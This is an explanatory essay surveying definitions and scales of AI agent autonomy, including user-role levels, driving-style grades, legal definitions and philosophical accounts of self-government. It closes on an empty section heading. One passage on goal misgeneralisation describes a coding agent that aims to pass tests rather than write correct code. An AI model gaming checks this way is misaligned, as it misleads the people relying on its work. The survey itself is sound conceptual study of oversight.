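# Defining and measuring the autonomy of artificial agents independently of their goals

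## What autonomy is taken to mean, and why goals are left out

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, and it is autonomous when it does so without a person directing it. Most researchers would accept these definitions, but they also use "autonomy" for several more specific properties, including one that a household thermostat has and one that many people would deny to any machine. The same system can therefore be highly autonomous under one definition and barely autonomous under another. This has become a practical problem because companies and private users now hand long pieces of work to AI agents. Most of these agents are programs in which a large language model (a neural network that learns from huge quantities of text) chooses actions and uses tools such as a web browser. People who hand over work to such a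 program need to know how much it will do before anyone checks on it.

Researchers have long struggled to define an agent. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, recalled Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" is embarrassing for agent researchers in the same way that "what is intelligence?" is embarrassing for the rest of the field. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, still found no standard answer. They compared OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" with Anthropic's definition of them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. These definitions reflect two different ideas of autonomy, since OpenAI's is about the absence of the user and Anthropic's is about where decisions are made.

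### The vocabulary

In the field's best-known textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig count something as an *agent* if one can describe it as using sensors to take in its surroundings and effectors to act on them. Franklin and Graesser, in *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, objected that if input counts as sensing and output as acting, every program is an agent. A usable definition has to be narrower. An agent senses its surroundings and acts on them in a directed way, like a program that reads a software project, edits the files and runs the tests. An agent's *environment* is whatever it senses and can change, and whether something is an agent depends partly on its environment. Franklin and Graesser noted that a robot whose only sensor is a camera is not an agent in a dark room.

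A *principal* is the person, organisation or other system on whose behalf an agent acts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives an example in which a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent. The chatbot is the principal for that exchange, though the paper uses the word "user". A *goal* is a state of the world that a system is directed towards, whether somebody assigned it or the system arrived at it alone. A thermostat's goal, for example, might be a room at 20 degrees.

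*Automation* describes how a task is done, while *autonomy*, in its most common sense, describes how far a system works without human involvement. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation as using technology to do tasks with less human involvement or none. For example, a firm automates a wages clerk's arithmetic when it has a program do it instead. For autonomy, the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scale from an agent that pauses for approval at frequent checkpoints to one that decides and executes on its own.

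*Agency* is the capacity to act on the world in a directed way, and some authors also require intentions. Feng and colleagues distinguish it from autonomy by comparing two agents. The first can only call a calculator, but it runs all day in the background of an application, unsupervised. The second has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback. The first therefore has less agency and more autonomy. *Capability* is how well a system performs a task, with or without help. A program may score very well on tests of skill and still have to ask before each step. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which discusses governing agents inside the oil company ExxonMobil, compares this to an employee who is fully able to do a job alone but still needs someone's signature first.

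Writers often conflate these terms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition of an AI agent. Read strictly, that definition excludes a program that asks permission at every step, however skilled it is. Sometimes the conflation is deliberate and harmless. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably because autonomy is the only defining property of an agent that its experiments vary. Outside such experiments, the defining properties vary separately, so they need separate terms.

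### Two definitions from the 1990s

Wooldridge and Jennings listed four properties of an agent in what they called the weak sense. It is autonomous, meaning that it operates "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and has some control over its actions and internal state. It has social ability, meaning that it communicates with other agents. It is reactive, responding in good time to changes in its environment. It is also pro-active, taking the initiative and showing goal-directed behaviour. An agent in this sense must show goal-directed behaviour, but its autonomy is defined separately, in terms of intervention and control. Wooldridge and Jennings kept a stronger sense of "agent" for systems that researchers describe or build in terms of knowledge, belief, intention and obligation.

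Franklin and Graesser reviewed about a dozen existing definitions and proposed their own. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and whose actions affect what it will sense later. They explained that the body of the definition doesn't need the word "autonomous", since a system that pursues its own agenda is already acting autonomously. An agenda can count as the system's own even if it consists of drives that evolved, as in animals, or goals that a designer built in.

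They then applied the definition to extreme cases. A thermostat counts as an autonomous agent because it senses the temperature and acts on it, which changes its own next reading. They accepted this result with good humour ("Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes"). A payroll program is not an agent, because its output does not normally affect its later input, and it runs once and then stays inactive until something calls it again.

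Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998), in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, accepted that a thermostat is autonomous but denied that it is an agent, because it cannot act flexibly, meaning that it takes no initiative and does not interact with others to solve a problem. Both sides of the debate over whether a thermostat is an agent agreed that it is autonomous, which is a reason to be cautious about treating autonomy alone as a sign of sophistication.

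Later definitions fall into three families. *Operational autonomy* is the extent to which a system works without human involvement, whatever its goal. *Intentional autonomy* is a system's capacity to hold, choose or revise its own goals or intentions. *Self-determination* is the extent to which a system's next state depends on its own earlier states and not on its environment.

The operational family clearly descends from Wooldridge and Jennings's clause about human intervention. A good early example of the intentional family is the work of Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno, which Sanchis (2007) summarises in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* as saying that an autonomous agent generates its own goals from its own motivations. Franklin and Graesser's definition is hard to place. Their phrase "its own agenda" sounds intentional, but a manufacturer can install such an agenda in a thermostat,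 so the requirement is much weaker than Luck and d'Inverno's.

Russell and Norvig wrote that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) identifies this idea as a common starting point for recent authors. Like self-determination, it concerns the origin of a system's behaviour rather than supervision. But percepts come from the environment, so an agent that learns everything from its surroundings is very autonomous by Russell and Norvig's standard and may score poorly on self-determination.

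### Why anyone would leave goals out

A definition of human autonomy that left out goals would be odd. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines people as autonomous when they can really form their own beliefs, values and goals and act on them without improper outside pressure. For machines, its entry on "autonomous planning" requires only that a system develop and carry out multi-step strategies with little or no human guidance, and does not specify whose goals those strategies serve.

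Goals are left out partly because they are hard to observe. In a failure called goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that fits all its training data but turns out to be the wrong one on new data. For example, if a company trains a coding agent only on projects where the correct program is also the one that passes the tests, an agent that aims to write correct code will behave identically to one that aims to pass tests. The two will behave differently only on a project with a faulty test. Anyone whose measure of autonomy depends on the agent's goal has to determine which of the two they have, but they can count how often a person had to step in without knowing the goal.

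There is also a standing dispute about whether machines have goals or intentions in any serious sense, and attributing them is suspiciously cheap. Wooldridge and Jennings quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who observed that one can coherently treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent, one that transmits current whenever it believes that we want it to. Nothing in the switch's behaviour refutes this. The description is merely useless, because we understand the mechanism and have a simpler account of it. Wooldridge and Jennings concluded that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description needs beliefs, desires and the like. That is a sensible rule for choosing descriptions, but it would make an awkward foundation for a measurement: an engineer who came to understand a system better might find that it needed fewer intentions, and its autonomy would fall although nothing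 in the system had changed. (For very complex systems, they added, a mechanical account may stay impracticable even when the engineer has the full blueprint.)

Recent authors mostly avoid the dispute. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some people deny that artificial agents can form true intentions, and say they use "intention" to mean only an impetus for action. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, do not require agents to have humanlike mental states. They point out that a robot can cross a room and do complicated things in it without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's.

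The most practical reason to leave goals out is oversight, which means watching an agent while being able to step in. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without gradations of autonomy, regulators will hold very different agents to the same standards, burdening some needlessly and leaving dangerous gaps around others. A supervisor deciding how often to check on an agent needs to know how long it runs unchecked, and can find this out before knowing the agent's goals. But the harm the agent could do between checks depends on those goals, so a measure of autonomy that leaves them out supplies only one factor in an estimate of risk.

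"Independent of goals" is itself ambiguous, and its three meanings need separate names.

A definition is *goal-silent* when its wording does not refer to goals. Wooldridge and Jennings's clause on autonomy is goal-silent, but Franklin and Graesser's definition is not, because the word "agenda" refers to goals.

A measure is *goal-invariant* when changing only the agent's goal leaves the score the same. A goal-silent measure may not be goal-invariant. For example, an agent that must ask before deleting anything might spend an afternoon writing documentation without making a request, then stop every few minutes the next day when its principal tells it to clear out old files. A count of requests is goal-silent, but it would give this agent a different score each day. A definition can also mention goals without its result depending on which goal the agent has. Franklin and Graesser's definition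 refers to an agenda, yet turning a thermostat from 18 degrees to 22 does not change how the definition classifies it.

A definition is *mind-neutral* when people can apply it without attributing beliefs, desires or intentions to the system. It may still refer to goals, if "goal" means only the state towards which the system's behaviour tends. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account is mind-neutral in this way, because it concerns goal-directed actions that an agent can perform without a human-like inner life. Establishing one of these three kinds of independence does not establish the other two.

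### Five test cases

Each of the following systems pulls apart properties that usually travel together.

1. A thermostat. It reads the temperature, switches the heating on or off and thereby alters its next reading. Nobody touches it for months. Anyone whose definition makes it highly autonomous must either accept that or add a further requirement, as Jennings and colleagues did for agenthood when they asked for flexibility.

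2. A nightly payroll program. A scheduler starts it at midnight, it calculates everyone's wages, and it stops. No person takes part, so its operational autonomy looks high, although Franklin and Graesser would not call it an agent. Their refusal is less secure than it seems. If tonight's run updates running totals that tomorrow's run will read, the program's output does affect its later input.

3. A coding agent whose every action needs approval. It proposes an edit or a command, shows it to a programmer and waits for an answer. It may be better at the work than the programmer is.

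4. The same agent with approvals switched off. The model, the tools, the task and the goal are all as before, and someone has changed one setting. Any measure of operational autonomy that gives this agent the same score as its supervised twin has failed. A measure of intentional autonomy has no obvious reason to tell them apart, since the change of setting gave the agent no new goal and no new power to choose one.

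5. A system told to choose its own goals. An operator gives it money, tools and a single instruction, to decide for itself what to pursue, and it does so. Every goal it then adopts is its own choice, and every one of them also carries out an order. Franklin and Graesser considered the mirror image, an agent whose only drive is to do whatever a man named George tells it. They ruled that it acts autonomously, because consulting George and obeying him both serve its own drive, and they admitted that it sits on the fuzzy boundary of their notion.

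## Autonomy as working without human involvement

On the operational account, an agent's autonomy depends only on how little people have to do while it works, regardless of whose wishes it serves. Feng and colleagues give the fullest recent version. Without referring to the agent's goals, they define autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement". The word "designed" makes autonomy depend on how developers set the agent up, rather than on what it could do if they left it alone. A "user" is whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI system, and "involvement" ranges from steering every action to light supervision.

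### The user's five roles

Feng and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy by the role the user plays at each. They illustrate the levels with an imaginary agent that can browse the web, operate a computer's graphical interface, run code and write documents. At each level, the agent gets the same job of finding out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

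At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who decides what to look up and in what order, and the agent helps on demand. It suggests search terms when the user opens a browser, summarises a report when the user clicks a button and completes lines of code once the user starts on a dataset. It may propose a step unprompted, but it takes the step only if the user approves. It doesn't make choices that depend on the user's judgement, such as which data source to trust. Microsoft Copilot, as it stood in June 2025, is one example.

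A level 2 user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, and the user rewrites it and divides up the work, perhaps giving the agent the reading and keeping the data analysis. The user can edit anything the agent has written and take over its work at any time. If the agent hits a paywall, it tells the user, who decides whether to get the article. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator belongs at this level.

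At level 3 the user becomes a *consultant*. The agent plans and does nearly all the work, but asks the user which literature to explore further and whether its references are reliable. The user can comment, pause the work and ask for changes to earlier steps. For example, if the user wants the data analysis to wait until the research questions are ready, the agent revises its plan. But the user cannot freely edit the output, and may be unable to take over and finish the job by hand. Google's Gemini Deep Research is an example of a level 3 agent.

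The level 4 user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to do something consequential. The user can specify in advance which actions need approval. The agent displays its plan but does not wait for comments on it. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference from level 3 with the format of the final report. A level 3 agent might ask what format the user would like, whereas a level 4 agent chooses a casual document with bullet points and asks for a yes or no. They put the coding agent Devin at level 4 and warn that approvers may stop reading what they approve.

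At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch. When the agent meets an obstacle, it keeps trying or finds a way around it. The examples are Voyager, which explores the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which carries out research projects and writes them up. Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of such agents outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors compound when nobody corrects them. They allow for exceptions, such as an agent in a sealed simulation, or a task so complicated that a user's corrections would make the result worse.

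The user's control over the work decreases from level 1 to level 5, but communication is most frequent and richest at level 2. Measuring autonomy by counting messages would therefore rank a busy level 2 agent as less autonomous than a level 1 assistant that mostly waits in the background.

Each level also combines several powers (to plan, edit, take over, approve and stop), and a real agent can match different levels on different powers. The coding agent from the test cases that needs approval for every action makes its own plans, which is typical of level 3 and upwards, but can't change a line without a programmer's consent, which is typical of level 1. Feng and colleagues would probably place it low, since they write that even a capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. With approvals off, it moves to level 4 or 5, depending on whether it still stops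 for passwords and dangerous commands. So the scale distinguishes the supervised agent from the unsupervised one, although the exact grade takes some interpretation.

### Autonomy, capability and agency

Feng and colleagues' central claim is that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. Their main evidence is that the imaginary agent keeps the same model and tools at all five levels. Developers can make a strong agent ask for feedback at regular intervals, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined task. If this is right, a developer can lower a product's autonomy without making the model less capable, and a regulator can ask for this.

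Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. To get one, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher.

The details of the certification scheme qualify the claim that autonomy is separate from capability. A certificate covers one set of technical specifications and one environment. If a developer adds a tool that can alter a database, the agent may need approval in new situations, and the developer has to renew the certificate. A change in capability can therefore shift the level of autonomy, even though capability does not determine it. The proposed evaluation links autonomy to capability more closely than the definition does, because it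 looks for the least help an agent needs to succeed. An agent skilled enough to pass such a test alone could still have settings that make it consult a human.

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, contrasting an unsupervised agent that has only a calculator with a well-equipped one that keeps asking for feedback. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, give a more realistic pair of examples from public administration. Their "supertool" has high agency but low autonomy, since it can update a database record or send a formal notice, but an official triggers every step. Their "autonomous monitor" scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard with nobody directing it, but its agency is low because it cannot change official records.

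Safin and Balta nevertheless object that the two dimensions are coupled in practice. The more autonomously an agent works, the fewer chances people have to correct its mistakes, so its work is reliable only if it is limited to tasks it can handle alone. The range of powers that one can sensibly give the agent therefore narrows as its autonomy rises and widens with more supervision. Legal duties also limit an autonomous agent's powers by reserving certain decisions for people.

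This is a good argument about which combinations are wise, but it doesn't show that autonomy and agency are the same property. Safin and Balta draw them as perpendicular axes. Their chart includes an agent that carries out a whole procurement process alone, writing to official records at every step, and they say only that such an agent is the hardest kind to deploy. Their point does count against treating a level of autonomy as a level of danger, and Feng and colleagues accept this. They imagine one agent that can earn money entirely on its own and another that can do so once somebody clicks "approve", and they judge the risks to be similar.

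### A scale adapted from driving

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and grade it from A.0 to A.5. They adapted the grades from the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels of driving automation, which run from a car that a person drives entirely to one that needs no driver in any conditions.

| Grade | What the system can do | What is left to the principal |
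|---|---|---|
| A.0 | Act only as the principal dictates | Everything |
| A.1 | Carry out a single automated task | Direct oversight of all other tasks |
| A.2 | Carry out a range of automated tasks | Staying engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3 | Perform most tasks independently | Input on critical decisions |
| A.4 | Perform all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Oversight when those circumstances do not hold |
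| A.5 | Perform all tasks | Nothing |

Autonomy is one of four dimensions in their scheme, along with efficacy (how much the agent can change, and in what sort of environment), goal complexity and generality. The *Nature* article *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026) proposes the same four.

Such ladders are much older than language models. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) traces them to a 1950s scheme for factory automation and to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's late-1970s scheme for undersea robots. Most later versions kept the single hierarchy, in which the human operator is completely "out of the loop" at the top level.

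The same agent can get quite different grades on the two recent scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, an A.3 because it chooses its moves without oversight, but people have to start and end the games, deal with technical trouble and see that the tournament rules are followed. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, the person who asks for a game is the user, and asking does not count as involvement. Once play begins, the user can only watch or switch the system off, so AlphaGo is at level 5.

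Switching off approvals doesn't change what the coding agent is able to do. If the grade measures ability, as the repeated "can" suggests, the supervised and unsupervised versions get the same grade, perhaps A.3, even though they sit near opposite ends of the user-role scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel could reply that an agent's profile changes with the way people deploy it, a point they stress, and that some of their grades describe an arrangement (the principal "must remain engaged"). But two careful graders could disagree, because the scale describes ability in one clause and permission in the next. Permission is more useful to a supervisor who wants to know what will happen without a check.

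The highest levels of the two scales also differ. A level 5 observer has a log and an off switch, whereas at A.5 the principal has neither oversight nor control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think nobody should aim for A.5 unless the system is wholly contained, robustly aligned and significantly limited in what it can do. Voyager is at the top of the first scale but would fall short of A.5 because somebody can still switch it off. The meaning of "fully autonomous" therefore depends on the scale.

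### The wording in law and policy

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". *Recital 12* explains that such systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention. This is almost identical to the definition of operational autonomy. Article 3 also mentions objectives, but as a separate element, so the part about autonomy doesn't refer to goals.

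This condition is very easy to meet. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, it excludes only systems that work solely under full manual control. A system that needs a person to type in every input still qualifies if it then produces an output that nobody has specified exactly. A chatbot that answers only when prompted is therefore autonomous in this sense, and so is the coding agent that waits for approval, because it produces its proposals unaided. The Commission adds that providers should consider the level of autonomy when they plan human oversight, but it describes only the two extremes, manual operation and full autonomy.

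*The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a February 2026 working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), collects the features that existing definitions of AI agents and agentic AI mention most often. The OECD's summary of the paper, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes AI agents as perceiving and acting on their environment "with a degree of autonomy", using tools to achieve specific goals. "Agentic AI" generally refers to systems of several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods "with minimal human supervision". The OECD suggests that future classifications might distinguish systems by level of autonomy, but it doesn't say how to determine the level.

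*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes a different definition from ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terminology. The standard defines an autonomous system as one that can modify "its intended domain of use or goal" without external intervention, control or oversight. A coding agent that works all night on the task it was set is autonomous under the AI Act, but not under the standard unless it can also change its goal or domain of use. The European Commission cites the same standard to explain "inference", so a compliance officer who also looked up "autonomy" there would find a much stricter test than the Act's.

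Definitions also differ on whether the supervisor must be human. The Act refers to human involvement, while Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI system. A research agent that takes all its orders from a second agent, with no person involved, would be highly autonomous by the Act's wording but only level 1 on the user-role scale. Safin and Balta borrow that scale but agree with the Act's wording on this point, because they count replacing a human helper with a specialised sub-agent as a way to raise a system's autonomy. For human oversight, the Act's wording is the safer choice, because otherwise two agents that check each other's work could both be rated as having low autonomy even though no person was monitoring them.

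### Independent of whom, and over what

*Mind the Gap* (Jego, 2026) surveyed eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and the architectures of six leading developers, and criticised the legal definitions for treating autonomy as a single quantity. Porter and colleagues criticise scales of autonomy levels on similar grounds. A "level 3" car has a human ready to take over, but a "level 3" ship under one maritime scheme does not. Carmakers have started using "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" because the official levels do not fit their products. A system rated at a low level may also seem low-risk even though, for instance, its surroundings change too quickly for its operator to keep up.

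Badly drawn steps are not the only problem. Suppose an airline runs an agent that handles refund claims, and a hundred customers write in one night. The agent reads each claim, checks the booking and decides what the customer is owed. It pays the seventy claims below 200 euros at once, while the other thirty wait for a member of staff to approve them. Staff also write the rules on who qualifies, and they can halt the agent. Customers can only wait for the answer once they have sent their claims.

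By Feng and colleagues' definition, the agent's users are the customers, since they made the requests. The customers never stepped in, although other people did thirty times out of a hundred, so the agent seems to be at level 5. The customers have even slightly less control than a level 5 user, who has an off switch. If one treats the airline as the user, the agent is at level 4. Both levels are correct, but neither is useful without knowing who was counted as the user. The same ambiguity applies to self-driving taxis. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a Waymo car drives without human control but can call on remote staff in unusual situations, so it may be independent of its passenger while depending on the company.

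The cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone had an answer to this long before the current agents existed. As Sanchis reports, they treated autonomy as a relation with three places: agent X is autonomous *from* agent Y *about* goal B. They tied it to dependence, which comes partly from an agent's relations with others and partly from its own internal architecture. In these terms "How autonomous is it?" is an incomplete question, like "How far is it?" with no starting point. The refund agent gets several answers:

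| About what | Independent of the customer? | Independent of the airline? |
|---|---|---|
| A claim below 200 euros | Yes | Yes, case by case |
| A larger claim | Yes | No |
| The rules on who qualifies | Yes | No |
| Whether it keeps running | Yes | No |

No single level summarises this table, yet every entry is easy to check.

The table leaves open what counts as interference, since the customers obviously affect what the agent does. Barber and Martin, in *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, distinguish three ways others can intervene in an agent's work. Others can change its environment, as when an engineer cancels a flight and many customers file claims. They can influence its beliefs, as when a customer supplies a booking number. They can also take part in deciding which goals and subgoals it pursues, as when a supervisor turns down a payment. No agent is free of all three, and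 Barber and Martin argue that the third matters most for autonomy. They define an agent's degree of autonomy with respect to a goal as the degree to which the process of deciding how to pursue that goal is free from intervention by any other agent.

Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees because decision-making can be shared. Sanchis summarises four levels from the work of Barber and her colleagues: an agent may carry out another's orders, work with others towards a common goal, plan and carry out its own actions, or plan for others as well as itself. Barber and Martin describe agents that, as they work, reassign who makes the decisions for each goal and who must carry them out.

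This is a clear improvement on a single level, but it is harder to apply. Barber and Martin would class each interaction by its main effect, which they concede may be hard to identify without knowing how the agent works inside. The difficulty is severe for agents built on language models, which receive both facts and orders as text. A customer who writes "the delay was the crew's fault, so I am owed the higher amount" is supplying a belief and pressing for a decision in the same sentence. The account also requires a list of the agent's goals before any grading, so it is not goal-silent, though it is mind-neutral if "goal" means only an assigned task.

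Sanchis wanted a definition of autonomy that would also suit simple agents with no representation of goals. He defines autonomy with regard to an attribute, which is a well-defined property such as an agent's ability to move between computers or to copy itself. An agent is autonomous with regard to an attribute if it can choose nondeterministically among several policies for using it, and can change policy while it runs. A choice is nondeterministic if the same inputs can lead to different outcomes.

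He built one such agent to travel through a network of Linux machines and collect the names of logged-in users. It had two policies for movement, which were to hop to a random machine or to follow a circular route. At each step, a deterministic routine picked one of these policies. A second routine then chose at random whether to keep that choice, force a random hop, or do nothing, in which case the program ended. The random part was meant to shield the agent from any recurring form of command, while the deterministic part kept its behaviour coherent. The agent was therefore autonomous in its movement but not in its perception, for which it had only one policy.

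Naming the attribute is useful because an agent may choose its own route but not its own task. Requiring randomness is much less convincing. Under that requirement, a deterministic program that ran a warehouse unaided for a year would not be autonomous at all, while one that occasionally chose at random between two routes would be, even if a person watched every move. Unpredictability can make an agent harder to command, but it doesn't show that the agent is working without people.

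Porter and colleagues divide autonomy differently, by what people do. Their framework, INSYTE, rates a system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions, two of which concern independence from people. *Independence from intervention* is lowest for a system that cannot function without continuous human action and highest for one that needs no human action in any setting it is intended for. *Independence from oversight* is lowest when people monitor the system constantly, higher when they assess it at the end of each mission, and highest when they examine its records only after an accident.

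A system's independence from intervention can differ from its independence from oversight, since the law may require someone to watch a system that needs hardly any help. Porter and colleagues criticise Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale for merging the two. For example, when a programmer switches off the coding agent's approvals, its independence from intervention rises from about 0 to 4 or 5. Its independence from oversight may stay at 0 if the programmer watches every command, or rise to 3 if the programmer leaves and reads the finished code afterwards. Nobody could tell which had happened from the agent's settings alone.

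INSYTE, however, does not specify which people are involved. Its oversight axis covers "operators or users" together, so it would not by itself separate the refund agent's customers from the airline. A full description of an agent's autonomy needs Castelfranchi's "from whom", Barber and Martin's "over which goal" and INSYTE's distinction between people stepping in and only watching. That is a lot to cover on a product label, but manageable when assessing one particular agent.

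### The thermostat and the payroll program

Both of these systems run unattended but decide almost nothing, because a person has already settled what they will do for each possible input. If autonomy is simply working without human involvement, they seem to have more of it than the best coding agent on the market when that agent still needs its owner's approval to act. Many people would take that as proof that this definition is wrong.

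One solution is not to grade such systems. Feng and colleagues apply their levels only to systems that contain at least one AI model, which excludes an ordinary thermostat. The AI Act also excludes such systems by a criterion other than autonomy, the ability to infer how to produce an output. The European Commission treats this ability as indispensable, so systems that only follow rules written by people fall outside the definition. Under both approaches, whether a system qualifies depends on how it was built. Two thermostats could switch the heating on and off at the same moments, one by a hand-written rule and the other by a rule learned from data, and only the second could qualify. That may suit a law about AI, but it is odd for a measure of how much people have to do, since that is the same for both thermostats.

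*What is an intelligent system?* (2020) would give both systems some autonomy, but a low score. The score depends on how rarely people intervene and on the variety of situations the system can handle unaided. A thermostat works alone only within a narrow range of conditions, so it has little autonomy. This matches intuition, but the measure counts only situations in which the system performs well enough, so the score again depends partly on skill. A supervisor could no longer tell from a low score whether people often stepped in or the system was good at only one thing.

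Porter and colleagues better explain what these systems lack by distinguishing freedom from the operator, who is present while the system runs, from freedom from the engineer, who worked on it beforehand. They measure the engineer's influence by *underspecification*, the extent to which a system can reach its objectives without explicit instructions for doing so. A payroll program that follows fully written rules scores 0 on underspecification but can still score 5 on independence from intervention. AlphaGo's programmers, by contrast, did not write down which move to make in each position. The two kinds of freedom are easy to confuse because the familiar systems have either neither, like a hand drill, or both, like a robot that has learned to navigate a building.

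The relational accounts reach a similar result by looking at decisions. Barber and Martin write that the thermostat autonomously keeps the temperature within a range but does not autonomously choose the temperature. People who argue about whether it is autonomous are disagreeing about which of these goals matters more. *Towards Adaptive Categories* (2025) separates *process autonomy*, how independently a system operates, from *decision authority*, its right to decide. The nightly payroll run has a great deal of process autonomy and practically no decision authority, because managers set the wages and the law sets the deductions.

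Given that distinction, the simplest reply is to accept the high score, because a firm that uses a program to pay five thousand people should know that the program runs unattended. If a programmer introduces an error on Monday afternoon, the program will have calculated five thousand wrong payslips by Tuesday morning. The effect on the staff is the same even though the program made no decisions.

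## Autonomy as having goals or intentions of one's own

The payroll program runs unattended, but it has no say in what anyone earns. Many philosophers would therefore deny that it is autonomous at all. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and the intentional account takes it literally:

1. Autonomy is self-government.
2. To govern itself, a system must be able to adopt, endorse or revise the ends it works towards.
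3. A system that only chooses the means to ends that others have assigned cannot do this.
4. Such a system is therefore not autonomous, however long it works alone.

Most engineers would reject the first premise because they use "autonomy" to mean working without supervision, so the disagreement is largely about what the word means. The second premise is a substantive claim about self-government, and support for it comes from writers working on quite different problems.

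### Adopting and endorsing ends

The idea that self-government means self-legislation comes from Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1785 that an autonomous will gives itself the law. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, explains this as a moral agent determining the principles of its own actions internally. Kant meant the moral law, which a rational agent could will everyone to follow. If a man sets out to get rich simply because he likes money, Kant would say that an inclination governs him, even though nobody else chose his goal. Theories of machine autonomy generally keep the idea of self-legislation without requiring that the law be moral.

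The American philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin explained endorsement through people's desires about their own desires, without appealing to a moral law. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want one, and if he lights up anyway, he acts on a desire that he rejects. Frankfurt called a creature a "wanton" if it acts on its strongest desire and doesn't care which desire that is. Dworkin defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order ones. A machine with several goals and a fixed rule for weighing them is still a wanton by Frankfurt's definition.

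In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) wanted a definition that programmers could build from. They sort everything into three nested classes, specified in Z, a formal language for describing software. An *object* is anything with attributes and possible actions. An *agent* is an object with at least one goal, and an *autonomous agent* is an agent with motivations.

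Something can be an agent in this sense even if its goal is someone else's. A coffee cup is an agent while it holds somebody's coffee and goes back to being an object when it serves no purpose. A waiter has to work out whether a half-full cup of lemon tea is still a customer's agent before clearing it away. Such agents get their goals from other agents, which may have got them from others in turn. Luck and d'Inverno argue that this chain must end in agents that generate their own goals, which they call autonomous.

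Goals of this kind come from motivations, which are desires or preferences that can lead an agent to adopt goals. Greed, for example, is a motivation that may produce the goal of robbing a bank, but unlike that goal, it doesn't describe a state of the world. Luck and d'Inverno's main example is a factory robot with three motivations. "Achievement" makes it fit tyres to cars, "hunger" makes it recharge when its power is low, and "self-preservation" makes it pause before it overheats. They call the robot autonomous because it generates these goals in response to its circumstances and nobody imposes them.

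The robot is a weaker case than greed. Its "achievement" consists of fixing tyres onto cars on a production line, which is what the factory's owner wants, and its "hunger" looks much like a thermostat's goal applied to a battery. Somebody chose and installed these motivations. The chain of borrowed goals stops at the robot only because Luck and d'Inverno do not ask where its motivations came from. They also treat autonomy as absolute, meaning that an agent either has it or lacks it in every context, which leaves no room for Castelfranchi's question of whom the agent is autonomous from.

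### Weak and strong autonomy

Yamada names the two kinds of autonomy contrasted in the argument's third premise. *Weak autonomy* is the ability to choose and carry out actions by one's own judgement, in pursuit of goals that come from outside. *Strong autonomy* is the ability to set one's own goals and values and act on them. Yamada sorts the functions a designer would have to build into three levels, each dependent on the one below.

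| Level | What it adds | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perceiving, remembering, describing a situation, moving | Reactive |
| 2 | Weighing perceptions and memories to select an action | Weakly autonomous |
| 3 | Rebuilding any of these functions, including the one that evaluates actions | Strongly autonomous |

Yamada's scheme does not require the system to be conscious. Yamada takes the standpoint of someone who interacts with the system and can see only its behaviour. The scheme is a plan for designers, and Yamada did not build or test a system that follows it.

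The coding agent is weakly autonomous with or without approvals. The system told to choose its own goals is harder to classify, because it may choose them according to preferences it cannot change. It would then choose its goals but not its values, which is only part of strong autonomy. Level 3 also covers more than choosing ends, so evidence of self-modification is not enough to show strong autonomy. For example, a robot that rewrites its vision software to see better is modifying itself, but its goals may all stay the same.

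### Whether a machine could revise its final goal

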